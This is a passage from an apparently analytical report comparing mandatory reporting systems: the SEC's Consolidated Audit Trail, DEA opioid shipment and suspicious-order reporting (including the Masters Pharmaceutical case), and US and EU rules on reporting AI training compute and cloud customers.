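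Regulators saw the crash as it happened, but they took longer to find out who had sent which orders. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator published their full findings on 30 September 2010, 147 days after the crash. They needed part of that time for analysis, so slow data collection does not explain the whole delay.

Collecting the data was slow because no single system covered the whole market. Blue sheets left out orders that had not led to a trade. FINRA ran one database of orders, which its predecessor had agreed in a 1996 settlement to build for Nasdaq shares. The options exchanges had agreed in 2000 to build another. The exchanges also kept their own records in different formats.

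These sources were hard to combine. A broker might split an order for 100,000 shares among three exchanges, each of which gives its part a different number. Without a shared identifier, an analyst has to work out from the time, price and size which parts belong together. The SEC describes assembling such records as "cumbersome, complex, and time-consuming" and prone to error.

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders across the whole market, less than three weeks after the crash. Agencies rarely draft a complex rule that quickly, so the crash probably added urgency to an existing plan. The SEC also gave a reason that went beyond the crash, arguing that trading had become too fast, and was spread over too many venues, for the old data sources to be adequate.

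| Date | Event | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2010 | The SEC proposes the audit trail | 20 days |
| 30 September 2010 | Regulators publish their findings on the crash | 147 days |
| July 2012 | The SEC orders the exchanges and FINRA to design the system | 2 years |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves their design | 6½ years |
| July 2024 | The exchanges and FINRA tell the SEC that the system is complete | 14 years |

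Regulators began to benefit before 2024. The SEC let brokers phase in their reports from 2020, and FINRA shut down its older order database in September 2021 because the new data had become reliable enough. Even so, setting up automatic reports took far longer than the investigation that had shown they were needed.

### Every order by the next trading day

The audit trail effectively has no reporting threshold. Brokers and exchanges must report every order in a listed share or option, including when they received it, where they sent it, and whether they changed, cancelled or completed it. The reports are due by the next trading day. A FINRA subsidiary then links the records of each order from start to finish, so the spoofer's cancelled offer appears beside the 1,000-share purchase.

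| System | What creates the duty to report | What regulators receive | What they do not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sheets | A request | Completed trades, with customers' names | Orders that did not lead to a trade |
| Large-trader rule | Passing a daily or monthly threshold, then a request | The trader's registration, and completed trades on request | Registrations from smaller traders, and uncompleted orders |
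| Consolidated Audit Trail | Any order | Every step of the order by the next trading day | Customers' names, since 2026 |

Because the data arrive without a request, regulators can search them for manipulation before anyone has complained or named a suspect. But the deadline does not guarantee that they will. The system received 154 trillion records in 2024, and only software can search that many. The linked version also takes longer than the raw reports, and to save money, the SEC relaxed the deadlines for linking in September 2025.

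FINRA has consistently defended the principle of a consolidated audit trail. In its June 2026 response to the SEC, FINRA (2026) argued that such a trail supports market integrity and benefits investors and the industry.

### Why the audit trail costs so much

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the audit trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges and FINRA approved a budget of more than $248 million for 2025. Building it had cost over $500 million by then, according to the law firm Katten. SEC chairman Paul Atkins complained in May 2025 that the audit trail "has quite an appetite for data and computer power" (ThinkAdvisor, 2025).

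The main cause is the volume of trading messages. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, less than a tenth of the number in 2024. Options account for much of the growth. Firms that constantly offer to buy and sell options update their prices by computer, and the median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The system has no minimum size to filter out these messages, so its cost depends on how many the traders' computers send.

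At the 2024 volume, the audit trail's $248 million budget comes to about $1.60 per million records, whereas FinCEN estimates that a single CTR costs a bank at least $3.40. This comparison somewhat understates the audit trail's cost, because the budget excludes what brokers spend on preparing their reports.

Cost control was also weak because the people who approved the budget could pass on much of the bill. FINRA and each exchange have a vote on the committee that runs the system, but brokers have none. FINRA has complained that four groups of commonly owned exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes. A funding plan that the SEC approved in 2023 would have allowed the exchanges to shift their share of the cost to brokers, who could then charge investors.

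Regulators have since cut costs substantially while keeping the daily reports. They relaxed the rules for processing options quotes, moved older data to cheaper storage and allowed the system to delete data after five years. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate, but it covers far more records.

### How the privacy objection brought back requests

The original design would have stored customers' personal details alongside their orders. Critics feared both hackers and the government. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reported that Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". A lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data strengthened the critics' case.

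The SEC removed the personal details in stages. In 2020 it stopped requiring social security numbers, dates of birth and individuals' account numbers. In February 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it extended that change to foreigners and companies, and let the system's operators delete the details they already held.

Regulators can still follow one customer's orders across several brokers, because the system gives each customer a code. To find out who the customer is, they must ask a broker, usually through a blue sheet. Regulators therefore now receive trading data automatically but customers' identities only on request. For example, they can search the whole market for spoofing, but they get a customer's name only after finding activity that warrants a request.

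This arrangement addresses concerns about hacking better than concerns about surveillance. A thief who copied the database would get trading histories without names, but the government still holds a record of every customer's trades and can identify any customer. The New Civil Liberties Alliance also objects, in *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025), that Congress never authorised the audit trail, and deleting names does not address that objection.

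Brokers also have to keep answering blue sheet requests, which the SEC once hoped to retire. In 2016, the SEC expected firms to report the same information through two systems for at most two and a half years. Blue sheet requests can now go back further than the audit trail because brokers must keep some records for six years.

### The audit trail's legal position in 2026

On 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the SEC's 2023 funding plan for the audit trail as "arbitrary and capricious" but left the system in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The American Securities Association had brought the case with Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. The court faulted the SEC for not updating its economic analysis after changing who would bear the cost.

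The SEC approved a replacement funding plan in March 2026. The exchanges and FINRA pay a third of the cost, the buyer's broker another third and the seller's broker the rest. The exchanges may not charge brokers a special fee to recover their third, but they can raise their general fees if the SEC finds the increase reasonable. The same two opponents have challenged this plan in the same court, with support from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, and from Senator Tom Cotton and 11 other members of Congress. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the audit trail at all, so a ruling against the SEC there could do more damage to the audit trail than one about fees.

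On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the system. The proposal would repeal the 2012 rule and have exchanges and brokers send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor. Congress would fund the system through the SEC's annual budget. FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and the brokers' trade association had supported public funding earlier in the year, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

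Investors would probably go on paying, because the law requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on the exchanges, which charge their members, who charge their customers. But the SEC would have more incentive to economise, because it would have to justify the cost to Congress every year.

The proposal would also require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, so the clocks of two compliant firms could differ by up to 100 milliseconds. If their records showed two events less than 100 milliseconds apart, the timestamps alone could not prove which came first. After another flash crash, investigators would have the orders by the next day but might still disagree about the sequence of the fastest ones.

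The public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule. The SEC has limited time because, under the current funding plan, the exchanges can no longer bill brokers for the system after 31 March 2028.

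## Opioid shipments: automatic data and suspicious orders side by side

American drug distributors, which sell medicines in bulk to pharmacies, must send the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) routine data on their sales of controlled drugs, much as brokers send data to the audit trail. They must also report suspicious orders, much as banks report suspicious transactions.

Both duties applied throughout the epidemic of addiction to opioids, which include oxycodone, hydrocodone and heroin. Opioid overdoses killed about 3 in every 100,000 Americans in 2000 and 15 in 2017, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). Heroin and other illegal opioids caused much of the later increase, but nearly 80% of the people who began abusing illegal opioids in the 2000s had started with prescription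 ones.

### How one order can require two reports

Suppose a pharmacy normally buys 10,000 oxycodone tablets a month from a distributor, then orders 25,000. If the distributor fills the order, it must include the sale in its next report to the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS), a DEA database that tracks controlled drugs from the manufacturer to the pharmacy. Firms have reported to ARCOS since the late 1970s, some monthly and others quarterly. The requirement has no minimum quantity, so the distributor would also have to report a sale of 100 tablets.

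A federal regulation, 21 CFR 1301.74(b), also requires the distributor to run a system for identifying suspicious orders and to notify DEA when it discovers one. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. An order two and a half times the usual size counts as suspicious unless the distributor finds a good explanation, such as a rival pharmacy closing nearby.

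The second duty covers orders that the distributor refuses, which never appear in ARCOS because no drugs change hands. DEA also expects a distributor to hold back a suspicious order unless the distributor investigates and finds that diversion (DEA's term for the movement of lawfully made drugs into the illegal market) is unlikely. A bank, by contrast, can file a SAR and go on serving the customer.

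### Shipment data that arrived a year late

DEA staff described ARCOS as their main data tool for detecting diversion. Headquarters used it to prepare "targeting packages", files that point investigators towards likely offenders. But the official in charge told the inspector general that the 2017 packages had to wait until all the 2017 data arrived, sometime in 2018. Problems that emerged in 2018 would go unnoticed until 2019, so a pharmacy whose purchases jumped in January 2018 could keep buying at that rate for at least 11 months before appearing in a package.

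The mixture of monthly and quarterly reports, which the inspector general blamed for the delay, explains only part of it. Even a firm that reports quarterly would normally send January's sales in the spring. DEA lost the remaining time by waiting for a full year of data. It could have ranked pharmacies by oxycodone purchases every quarter, and late reports could only have increased a pharmacy's total.

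ARCOS also left out some drugs because its designers had concentrated on those they considered most dangerous. Firms did not have to report nine opioids sold under more than 20 brand names. One was tramadol, which Florida's medical examiners had found in 949 people who died of overdoses. Firms also did not have to report sedatives such as diazepam to ARCOS, and one official said DEA was missing drug combinations as a result. More than 30% of opioid overdoses also involved a sedative of that type.

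ARCOS did cover oxycodone, so these gaps cannot explain the failure over that drug. DEA also knew the supply was growing, because it sets the maximum amount that manufacturers may produce each year. It raised the oxycodone limit from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013 and made no large cut until 2017. Meanwhile, headquarters assigned field offices so many scheduled inspections that they had little time to pursue the registered firms and doctors they suspected.

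The DEA also lost information about deaths that could have shown where the shipments were doing harm. In 2007 it closed a database of medical examiners' findings because the health department said its own system held the same information. The health department closed that system in 2011. The Anchorage Daily News article *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019) said the inspector general's review portrayed an agency "remarkably deficient in obtaining and using data".

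### Suspicious-order reports that DEA could not find

DEA created a central database for suspicious-order reports in 2008. By August 2017, about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report such orders, but the inspector general found reports from only eight of them in the database. All eight had violated DEA's rules and signed agreements to report directly to headquarters.

The other firms may still have reported suspicious orders, because the regulation required them to notify their local DEA office and DEA had no procedure for adding those reports to the central database. When the inspector general asked several offices for the reports, staff could not find them and did not know they were supposed to keep them. Field staff had no access to the central database until 2017, and one manager called it a "joke". As a result, nobody knows how many suspicious orders firms reported in those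 years.

The lost reports might have been hard to use anyway, because firms did not have to say why they considered an order suspicious. A DEA investigator might receive only the order and have to work out what was wrong with it, whereas a SAR includes a narrative explaining the bank's concern.

### Masters Pharmaceutical and its held orders

Records from Masters Pharmaceutical, a distributor that sold medicines to pharmacies across the United States, show how its staff handled orders that its software had flagged. In October 2008 the DEA accused Masters of failing to report suspicious hydrocodone orders from internet pharmacies. Masters settled in April 2009, paid $500,000 and agreed to improve its monitoring. Judge Pillard (2017) described how the new system was meant to work in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*.

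1. Software added up the doses of each controlled drug that a pharmacy had ordered in each of the previous six months. The highest monthly total became the pharmacy's limit.
2. If a new order took the pharmacy's 30-day total above this limit, the software held the order. It also held orders that were unusually frequent or oddly timed.
3. An employee phoned the pharmacy for an explanation, checked it independently and obtained a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month.
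4. If the evidence was consistent with a legitimate business, Masters shipped the order. Otherwise it reported the order to DEA and refused to fill it.

The software compared each pharmacy's orders only with its own past orders, so a pharmacy that had been selling 50,000 tablets a month to drug dealers for a year could order another 50,000 the next month without exceeding its limit. The limit could also rise gradually. If staff kept releasing held orders, a pharmacy that increased its purchases by 10% a month could more than triple them in a year.

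In practice, staff often skipped the investigation. DEA found that on hundreds of occasions Masters had neither reported a held order nor taken the steps needed to clear it. Sometimes employees deleted the order, or reduced it until it no longer triggered a hold and then shipped the smaller amount. A customer who splits up cash transactions to avoid a CTR does much the same thing, but here the seller made the change. These changes may have reduced the amount of oxycodone that reached the pharmacies, but they hid the pharmacies' attempts to buy more, and ARCOS would have shown only the smaller sale.

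DEA alleged that Masters had shipped millions of doses of oxycodone to eight illegitimate pharmacies in Florida and Nevada. One of them, Englewood Specialty Pharmacy, asked Masters in September 2008 to raise its oxycodone limit. The pharmacy said 30% of its prescriptions were for controlled drugs, but its dispensing list showed nearly 70%. Two months later, a consultant Masters had sent there reported that the pharmacy seemed to sell more narcotics than it admitted. Masters still did not report Englewood's unusually large orders after the settlement.

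The other pharmacies gave Masters reasons for concern too. At The Drug Shoppe, customers paid cash for 85% of their controlled prescriptions. Medical Plaza Pharmacy paid Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32, so it was hard to see how the pharmacy made a lawful profit. City View Pharmacy said it needed large amounts partly because it served two small nursing homes, but Masters had no record of their names.

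### When an order is suspicious

The DEA judge who first heard the case concluded that Masters had to report an order only if its staff decided that diversion was likely. Under that standard, she found one failure to report. On review, DEA's acting head decided that slight or inconclusive evidence was enough for suspicion. He found repeated violations and revoked the registration Masters needed to sell controlled drugs.

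The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the revocation on 30 June 2017. Pillard reasoned that an order that breaks a six-month trend is "unusual" in the ordinary sense of the word, and therefore suspicious unless the distributor investigates and dispels the suspicion. The court also agreed that size, pattern and frequency are only examples of what makes an order suspicious. Otherwise, a distributor that knew a pharmacy was supplying drug dealers would not have to report it as long as the pharmacy's orders stayed steady.

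A distributor can therefore handle an unusual order in several ways.

| What the distributor does | Must it report the order? | May it ship the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Does not investigate | Yes | No |
| Investigates first and resolves every warning sign | No | Yes |
| Investigates first but cannot resolve every warning sign | Yes | No |
| Reports immediately, then investigates and finds diversion unlikely | Yes | Yes |

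The shipping restrictions come from an earlier DEA decision. The court described them but did not rule on whether DEA had expanded them unlawfully, because Masters had lost its registration for failing to report. According to *DEA Administrative Decisions* (Hull, 2018), distributors still complained that the regulation was unclear.

### Why distributors reported too little

Banks tend to report too much because an unnecessary SAR does them little harm, but a distributor that files an unnecessary suspicious-order report can lose a sale, and possibly the customer if a competitor fills the order. A cloud company might likewise hesitate to report a customer who rents thousands of chips.

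This loss raises the cutoff for reporting in the simplified version of Takáts's model. The cutoff was c/(qF), the cost of a report divided by the expected fine for a missed case. If reporting also loses the firm a profit of m, the cutoff becomes (c + m)/(qF).

Suppose a report costs $200, the chance of punishment is 10% and the fine is $500,000, the amount Masters paid in 2009. A firm that loses nothing else by reporting will report any order with more than a 0.4% chance of diversion. A firm that would also lose $20,000 in profit will report only if the chance exceeds about 40%. A firm that would otherwise report too much may therefore report too little when it risks losing a valuable customer, even if the law and the fine stay the same.

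Slow penalties gave firms even less reason to report suspicious orders. A firm can usually keep selling while DEA decides whether to revoke its registration. In cases from fiscal years 2010 to 2017, which also involved doctors and pharmacies, DEA's head took an average of 302 days to decide after receiving a judge's recommendation. The average fell from 440 days in 2011 to 103 in 2017, but the 2017 figure covers only four cases. DEA published its order revoking Masters' registration nearly seven years after its first charges against the firm.

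Some later decisions were slower. The distributor Morris & Dickson filed objections to a judge's recommendation in October 2019, and DEA published *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023) more than three and a half years later.

DEA can stop sales at once with an immediate suspension order, but the inspector general found that it rarely did so from 2013. In 2016 Congress raised the standard of proof for these orders. A firm whose registration was revoked could apply for a new one the next day. DEA brought civil and administrative cases against more than a dozen distributors in the decade after 2006, but federal prosecutors did not file the first criminal charges against distributors until 2019, according to the Press Herald.

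Vague criteria gave firms room to act on these incentives. Distributors had repeatedly asked DEA for guidance on suspicious orders, according to Ropes & Gray's *DEA Announces Proposed Expansion of Controlled Substance Monitoring Requirements* (2020). When a rule is unclear, a bank can protect itself by filing a report, while a distributor can protect its sales by deciding the order is normal, so clearer criteria would probably reduce reports from banks and increase them from distributors.

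### What a distributor can and cannot see

Distributors replied that only DEA had the overall data. If a pharmacy buys 10,000 tablets from each of six distributors, each distributor sees an ordinary customer, while ARCOS shows purchases of 60,000. Banks have the same problem when a customer spreads cash deposits among them. Only the agency that receives every distributor's data can add up the purchases, and it won't see the pattern until it does.

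The distributors' trade group, the Healthcare Distribution Alliance (HDA), also blamed DEA for repeatedly raising production limits. Chain Drug Review's *HDA’s statement on Inspector General’s DEA report* quotes HDA spokesman John Parker as saying that the review confirmed many of the industry's longstanding concerns about DEA's oversight.

This defence is strong for a distributor that supplied a small part of a pharmacy's stock and saw nothing unusual, but much weaker for Masters, whose software had already held the orders. Distributors could also ask pharmacies for more information. Masters was supposed to collect lists of every drug a pharmacy had dispensed, whichever distributor had supplied it. Such a list can reveal purchases from competitors, although a dishonest pharmacy might falsify it.

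### The 2018 law and the rules today

In October 2018 Congress passed the SUPPORT Act, a broad law on opioid addiction. It made reporting suspicious orders a statutory duty and gave DEA one year to create a central database for the reports. DEA must also share them with state authorities, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §832*. The database opened on 23 October 2019, one day before the deadline, according to DEA's *Suspicious Orders Report System (SORS)*. A report to the database counts as notice to both headquarters and the local office, so a distributor no longer has to rely on a field office to forward it.

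The Act also addressed the distributors' complaint about data by requiring DEA to tell them, at least every quarter, how many distributors supply each pharmacy and the total quantity of opioids each one receives. A distributor can now find out that a customer also buys from five competitors, but the quarterly figures may arrive months after the orders.

The law did little to clarify what counts as suspicious, since it repeats the old examples of unusual size, pattern and frequency and allows for others. DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* (2023) confirms that the agency sets no numerical limits and leaves each firm to decide whether to set its own. Two distributors can therefore apply different limits to the same pharmacy.

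DEA proposed more detailed rules in *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020). According to DEA's supporting statement, firms would have to report a suspicious order within seven calendar days of receiving it. This deadline would also limit how long distributors could take to notice a problem, unlike a bank's deadline for a SAR, which runs from detection.

In October 2023, when the proposal was almost three years old (Gilbert 2023), DEA was aiming to finish the rule in February 2024. The old regulation was still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw. DEA's list of rules and notices from July to early December 2026 includes a notice on suspicious orders, dated 29 July, but no final rule.

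## Compute reporting rules, proposed and in force

Duties to report the computing power used for AI are far newer than those for cash or opioids, and the two most detailed American proposals never took effect. One would have required AI developers to notify the Commerce Department of very large training runs, and the other would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who might be training powerful models. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that put the duty on the developer.

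| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal for developers | Threshold: a very large run or cluster, existing or planned | Four fixed dates a year | Never took effect |
| US proposal for cloud companies: training reports | Knowledge that a foreign customer could train a covered model | 15 days | Never took effect |
| US proposal for cloud companies: identity records | Request | None for the records themselves | Never took effect |
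| EU notice | Threshold, or knowledge that a model will cross it | Two weeks | In force |
| EU information requests | Request | Set in each request | In force |
| EU incident reports | Knowledge of a serious incident | Without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Finding that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
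| US export rule | Application for a licence | With the application | In force |

### Thresholds for models and clusters

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The order also covered anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster, a group of machines connected closely enough to train one model together.

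The order used training compute to identify dual-use models. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even the lower threshold.

The Commerce Department turned the order into a proposed rule in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold and left biological models to a separate survey. It would cover a cluster if the network carried more than 300 gigabits per second and the machines could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Biden's order had set the network speed at 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data centre. The proposal dropped the single-site condition, so a company could not have avoided reporting just by dividing a fast cluster between two buildings.

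The cluster threshold is based on speed and the model threshold on total operations. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster needs about 100,000 of them to reach 10^20. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. Half as many chips would take 58 days, and their owner would have to report the run but not the cluster.

The proposal also specified how to count operations. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which the proposal counted as two operations. It excluded the doubled speeds that chip makers often advertise by assuming the chip can skip zeros. Without such rules, two firms with identical equipment could report figures that differed by a factor of two or more, and one might conclude that it had nothing to report.

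### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

Firms would have sent the notices to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls.

1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a firm emails BIS if it is carrying out a run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or plans to do so within six months.
2. BIS replies with questions. They must cover the firm's training plans, its protection against theft and sabotage, who owns and holds the model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
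3. The firm answers within 30 calendar days.
4. If an answer is incomplete, the firm has 14 days to correct it. If BIS wants something clarified, the firm has seven.
5. Once the firm has nothing more to report, it confirms this for seven quarters in a row and can then stop.

A threshold therefore triggered the first email, but most of the useful information would have come on request. Those requests would have been easier to make than a detective's under section 314(a), because each firm would already have identified itself, whereas the detective does not know which bank to approach.

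The six-month horizon would often have given officials early warning. A firm planning in April to start a run on 1 September would have had to report it by 15 April, 139 days before the start. But a firm that decided on 16 April to start on 1 May could have waited until 15 July to report it, 75 days into the run. If BIS had sent its questions that same day, the answers would have been due on day 105. Developers normally secure chips for such runs well in advance, so late decisions should be rare. A more likely problem is that a firm expects a run to finish below the threshold, then decides to extend it.

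BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them large technology firms. Fifteen companies would send 60 notices a year, and BIS estimated their total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. It also noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use. Epoch AI has since estimated Grok 4's training compute at about five times the threshold. As training compute grows, a fixed threshold covers more models, much as inflation has brought more transactions above the fixed threshold for cash reports. Biden had told the department to keep the thresholds up to date.

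The department relied for its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president survey industries important to national defence. BIS had already used the act on 26 January 2024 to send a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That survey was a request to known firms, whereas the quarterly rule would have required even developers unknown to BIS to report.

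President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, 101 days after the comment period closed. The department had not finalised the rule, so firms never had to file a quarterly notice. Congress had passed laws requiring reports on cash and opioids but not on compute, so Trump could cancel Biden's instructions without new legislation.

### What cloud companies would have kept and reported

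The January 2024 proposal covered infrastructure as a service, in which a customer rents processing, storage or networks and runs its own software on them. It combined two executive orders. Trump signed the first, Order 13984, in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. The second, Biden's, added the training of AI models.

Cloud companies would first have needed a programme of know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to obtain a name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. The provider would also have recorded the internet addresses from which the customer used the account, and kept all these records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Banks keep many of their records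 for five years. The Department of Commerce (2024) explained that investigators might need the records if they later suspected an account of hosting malicious activity. Under this part of the proposal, providers would therefore mostly have produced records only on request, although they would also have certified their programmes to the department every year.

The second duty would require providers to report without being asked. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a provider would report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. These capabilities included finding software vulnerabilities and automating attacks that trick people into revealing passwords.

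The duty depended on what the provider knew, so two providers with identical customers could have had different duties. The definition of knowledge came from export control law and covered near-certainty as well as "awareness of a high probability". The proposal used looser wording elsewhere. Its worked examples described a firm with "reason to believe" that a customer would train such a model, and the department's explanation said a provider would commit a violation by not reporting a transaction it "knows or should know" of. The last phrase resembles "has reason to suspect" in the rule for SARs.

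Unlike a SAR, the cloud report required no sign of wrongdoing. A foreign university training a large model for medical research could have triggered one, because the test was what the model could do if misused. The report relied on the firm's judgment, like a suspicion report, but also covered lawful activity, like a threshold report.

### What a provider would have had to infer

A provider that wanted to comply would have had to work out several things about a customer's project:

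- whether the customer was a foreign person or was acting for one
- whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one
- how many operations the whole run would take, including any part on another company's machines
- whether the model would meet technical conditions that the department had not yet published

Suppose a foreign customer rents 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days. The chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations at full speed, but only about 6 × 10^25 at 40% of peak speed, which is below the 10^26 threshold. The provider could not tell from its rental records alone whether a training run would exceed the threshold, and the customer might be training ten smaller models or none.

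Biden's order included an interim definition, which made the missing technical conditions less of a gap. Until the department decided otherwise, a model counted if it took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of the size the order specified. If the department had kept that definition, the provider would have had to judge whether someone else's run would pass a fixed threshold.

The department's examples show how early a report could fall due. In one, a foreign company signs a contract to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. Signing the contract creates the duty to report, perhaps months before training starts. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for computing time, which it has reason to believe will go towards a qualifying model. In a third, an American firm agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client,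 and the duty begins when the firm realises partway through that changes to the training will make the model a qualifying one.

The deadline was 15 calendar days from the transaction "occurring" or from the provider's knowledge of it. The text did not explain which date governed when the two differed. If a provider learned in June that a contract signed in January would produce a qualifying model, its report was already months overdue under the first reading, while the second gave it another 15 days. For sales through foreign resellers, the provider had to file within 30 days of the transaction, although a reseller might not learn the relevant facts until day 40.

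Each report had to include the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the customer's security practices, and any serious theft of model data in the previous four years. A provider would have had to get most of this from the customer.

### Objections from industry and civil liberties groups

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, argued that the definition gave providers no way to tell which models counted. It said almost any model could help a criminal, even if only by generating telephone numbers to dial, so providers would have to treat every foreign customer's AI project as reportable. The proposed penalties made this prediction of defensive filing plausible. The civil maximum was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, so a missed report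 on a $100 million contract could have cost $200 million.

Like a drug distributor, a provider that reported would also have risked losing a valuable customer, in this case to a foreign cloud company. The sums on both sides would have grown with the size of the contract, so it is hard to predict which pressure would have been stronger.

The coalition's second argument was that providers cannot monitor what their customers run. The USCBC (2024), a council of American companies that do business with China, added that customers store highly sensitive data in the cloud and would stop if providers could look at it. Both are right that a provider normally cannot inspect a model or judge what it can do. But the provider can see how much computing a customer uses, and a customer that wants tens of thousands of chips will usually have to negotiate for them. The objection is therefore stronger for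 ordinary accounts than for the largest runs, the ones Biden's thresholds covered.

The coalition suggested letting providers rely on a certificate from the customer. That would put the duty to measure on the customer, as the SEC's large-trader rule does, so it could cover a training run spread over three cloud companies. But someone training a model for cyberattacks would probably sign a false certificate.

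Critics also raised a legal problem that changing the definitions would not have solved. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what providers can tell the government about their customers without a subpoena or other legal process. The SIIA (2024), a software industry association, argued that the Act protected customers' names, addresses and payment details, and that continuous logging of internet addresses would need a court order. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) objected that the reporting requirement took no account of the Act. If they were right, Congress would have had to authorise the reports, as it did for banks, because the department could not override a statute by regulation. The requirement for identity records might have survived in part, since investigators could have obtained those records with a subpoena.

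Eleven trade associations, in a letter published by CCIA (2024), also doubted that the identity checks would work, because hackers would supply false details. They cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse of American servers. The committee consists largely of industry executives, so its view was not independent. It was also considering hackers, who can do damage with a cheap server and a stolen credit card. A training run of 10^26 operations costs far too much to charge to a stolen card, and someone who pays such a bill is easier to trace.

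The two duties also differed greatly in how many firms they covered. The department thought the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure included every American telecommunications reseller, most of which the department did not expect to be affected. It estimated that checking a new customer would cost $39 and that the industry's annual cost for these checks would be between $78,000 and $71.5 million. The coalition called the estimate far too low and cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Banks' reviews are more thorough than a cloud sign-up needs to be, but one of the coalition's members expected a small company to spend over $1 million to set up its programme.

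Very few of these firms could host a training run large enough to report. The trade associations asked the department to split the proposal in two and limit the training reports to customers from countries of concern. Splitting the proposal would have let the department set a narrow reporting duty for a handful of large providers without first deciding how every web host should identify its customers. Limiting the reports by country would have reduced their number but also given foreign developers a reason to rent chips through a company in a friendly country.

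The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. In April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the department as processing the comments. Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the instruction behind the training reports, but it did not affect his own 2021 order on identity checks.

### The EU's notice before the threshold

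Under the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, the developer has to provide information, rather than the cloud company. Under Article 51, EU regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, a tenth of the American figure. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides.

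Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The second condition matters more because it can apply before training starts. A run planned for 3.5 × 10^25 operations passes the threshold less than a third of the way through, but the developer knows the planned total beforehand. The Act's preamble justifies the condition on the grounds that developers must allocate computing power in advance and can therefore foresee the total. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should estimate it before the main training run begins. If they do, the notice can arrive before the run has made much progress.

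Under the American cloud proposal, a cloud company would have been guessing about a customer's plans, whereas here an AI developer knows its own. But an outsider cannot easily check when a developer knew. A company might leave the length of a run undecided, describe it as an experiment and extend it week by week. To prove that the notice was late, officials would need internal plans and emails.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission's AI Office may talk to the developer informally first. The Act thus combines a threshold trigger with a request trigger, so the Commission learns who the developer is from the notice required at the compute threshold and can then request details.

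If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model as the Act requires, the Commission can designate the model itself if it learns of the model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to such a model. Both routes depend on clues such as published test results or news of a large data centre.

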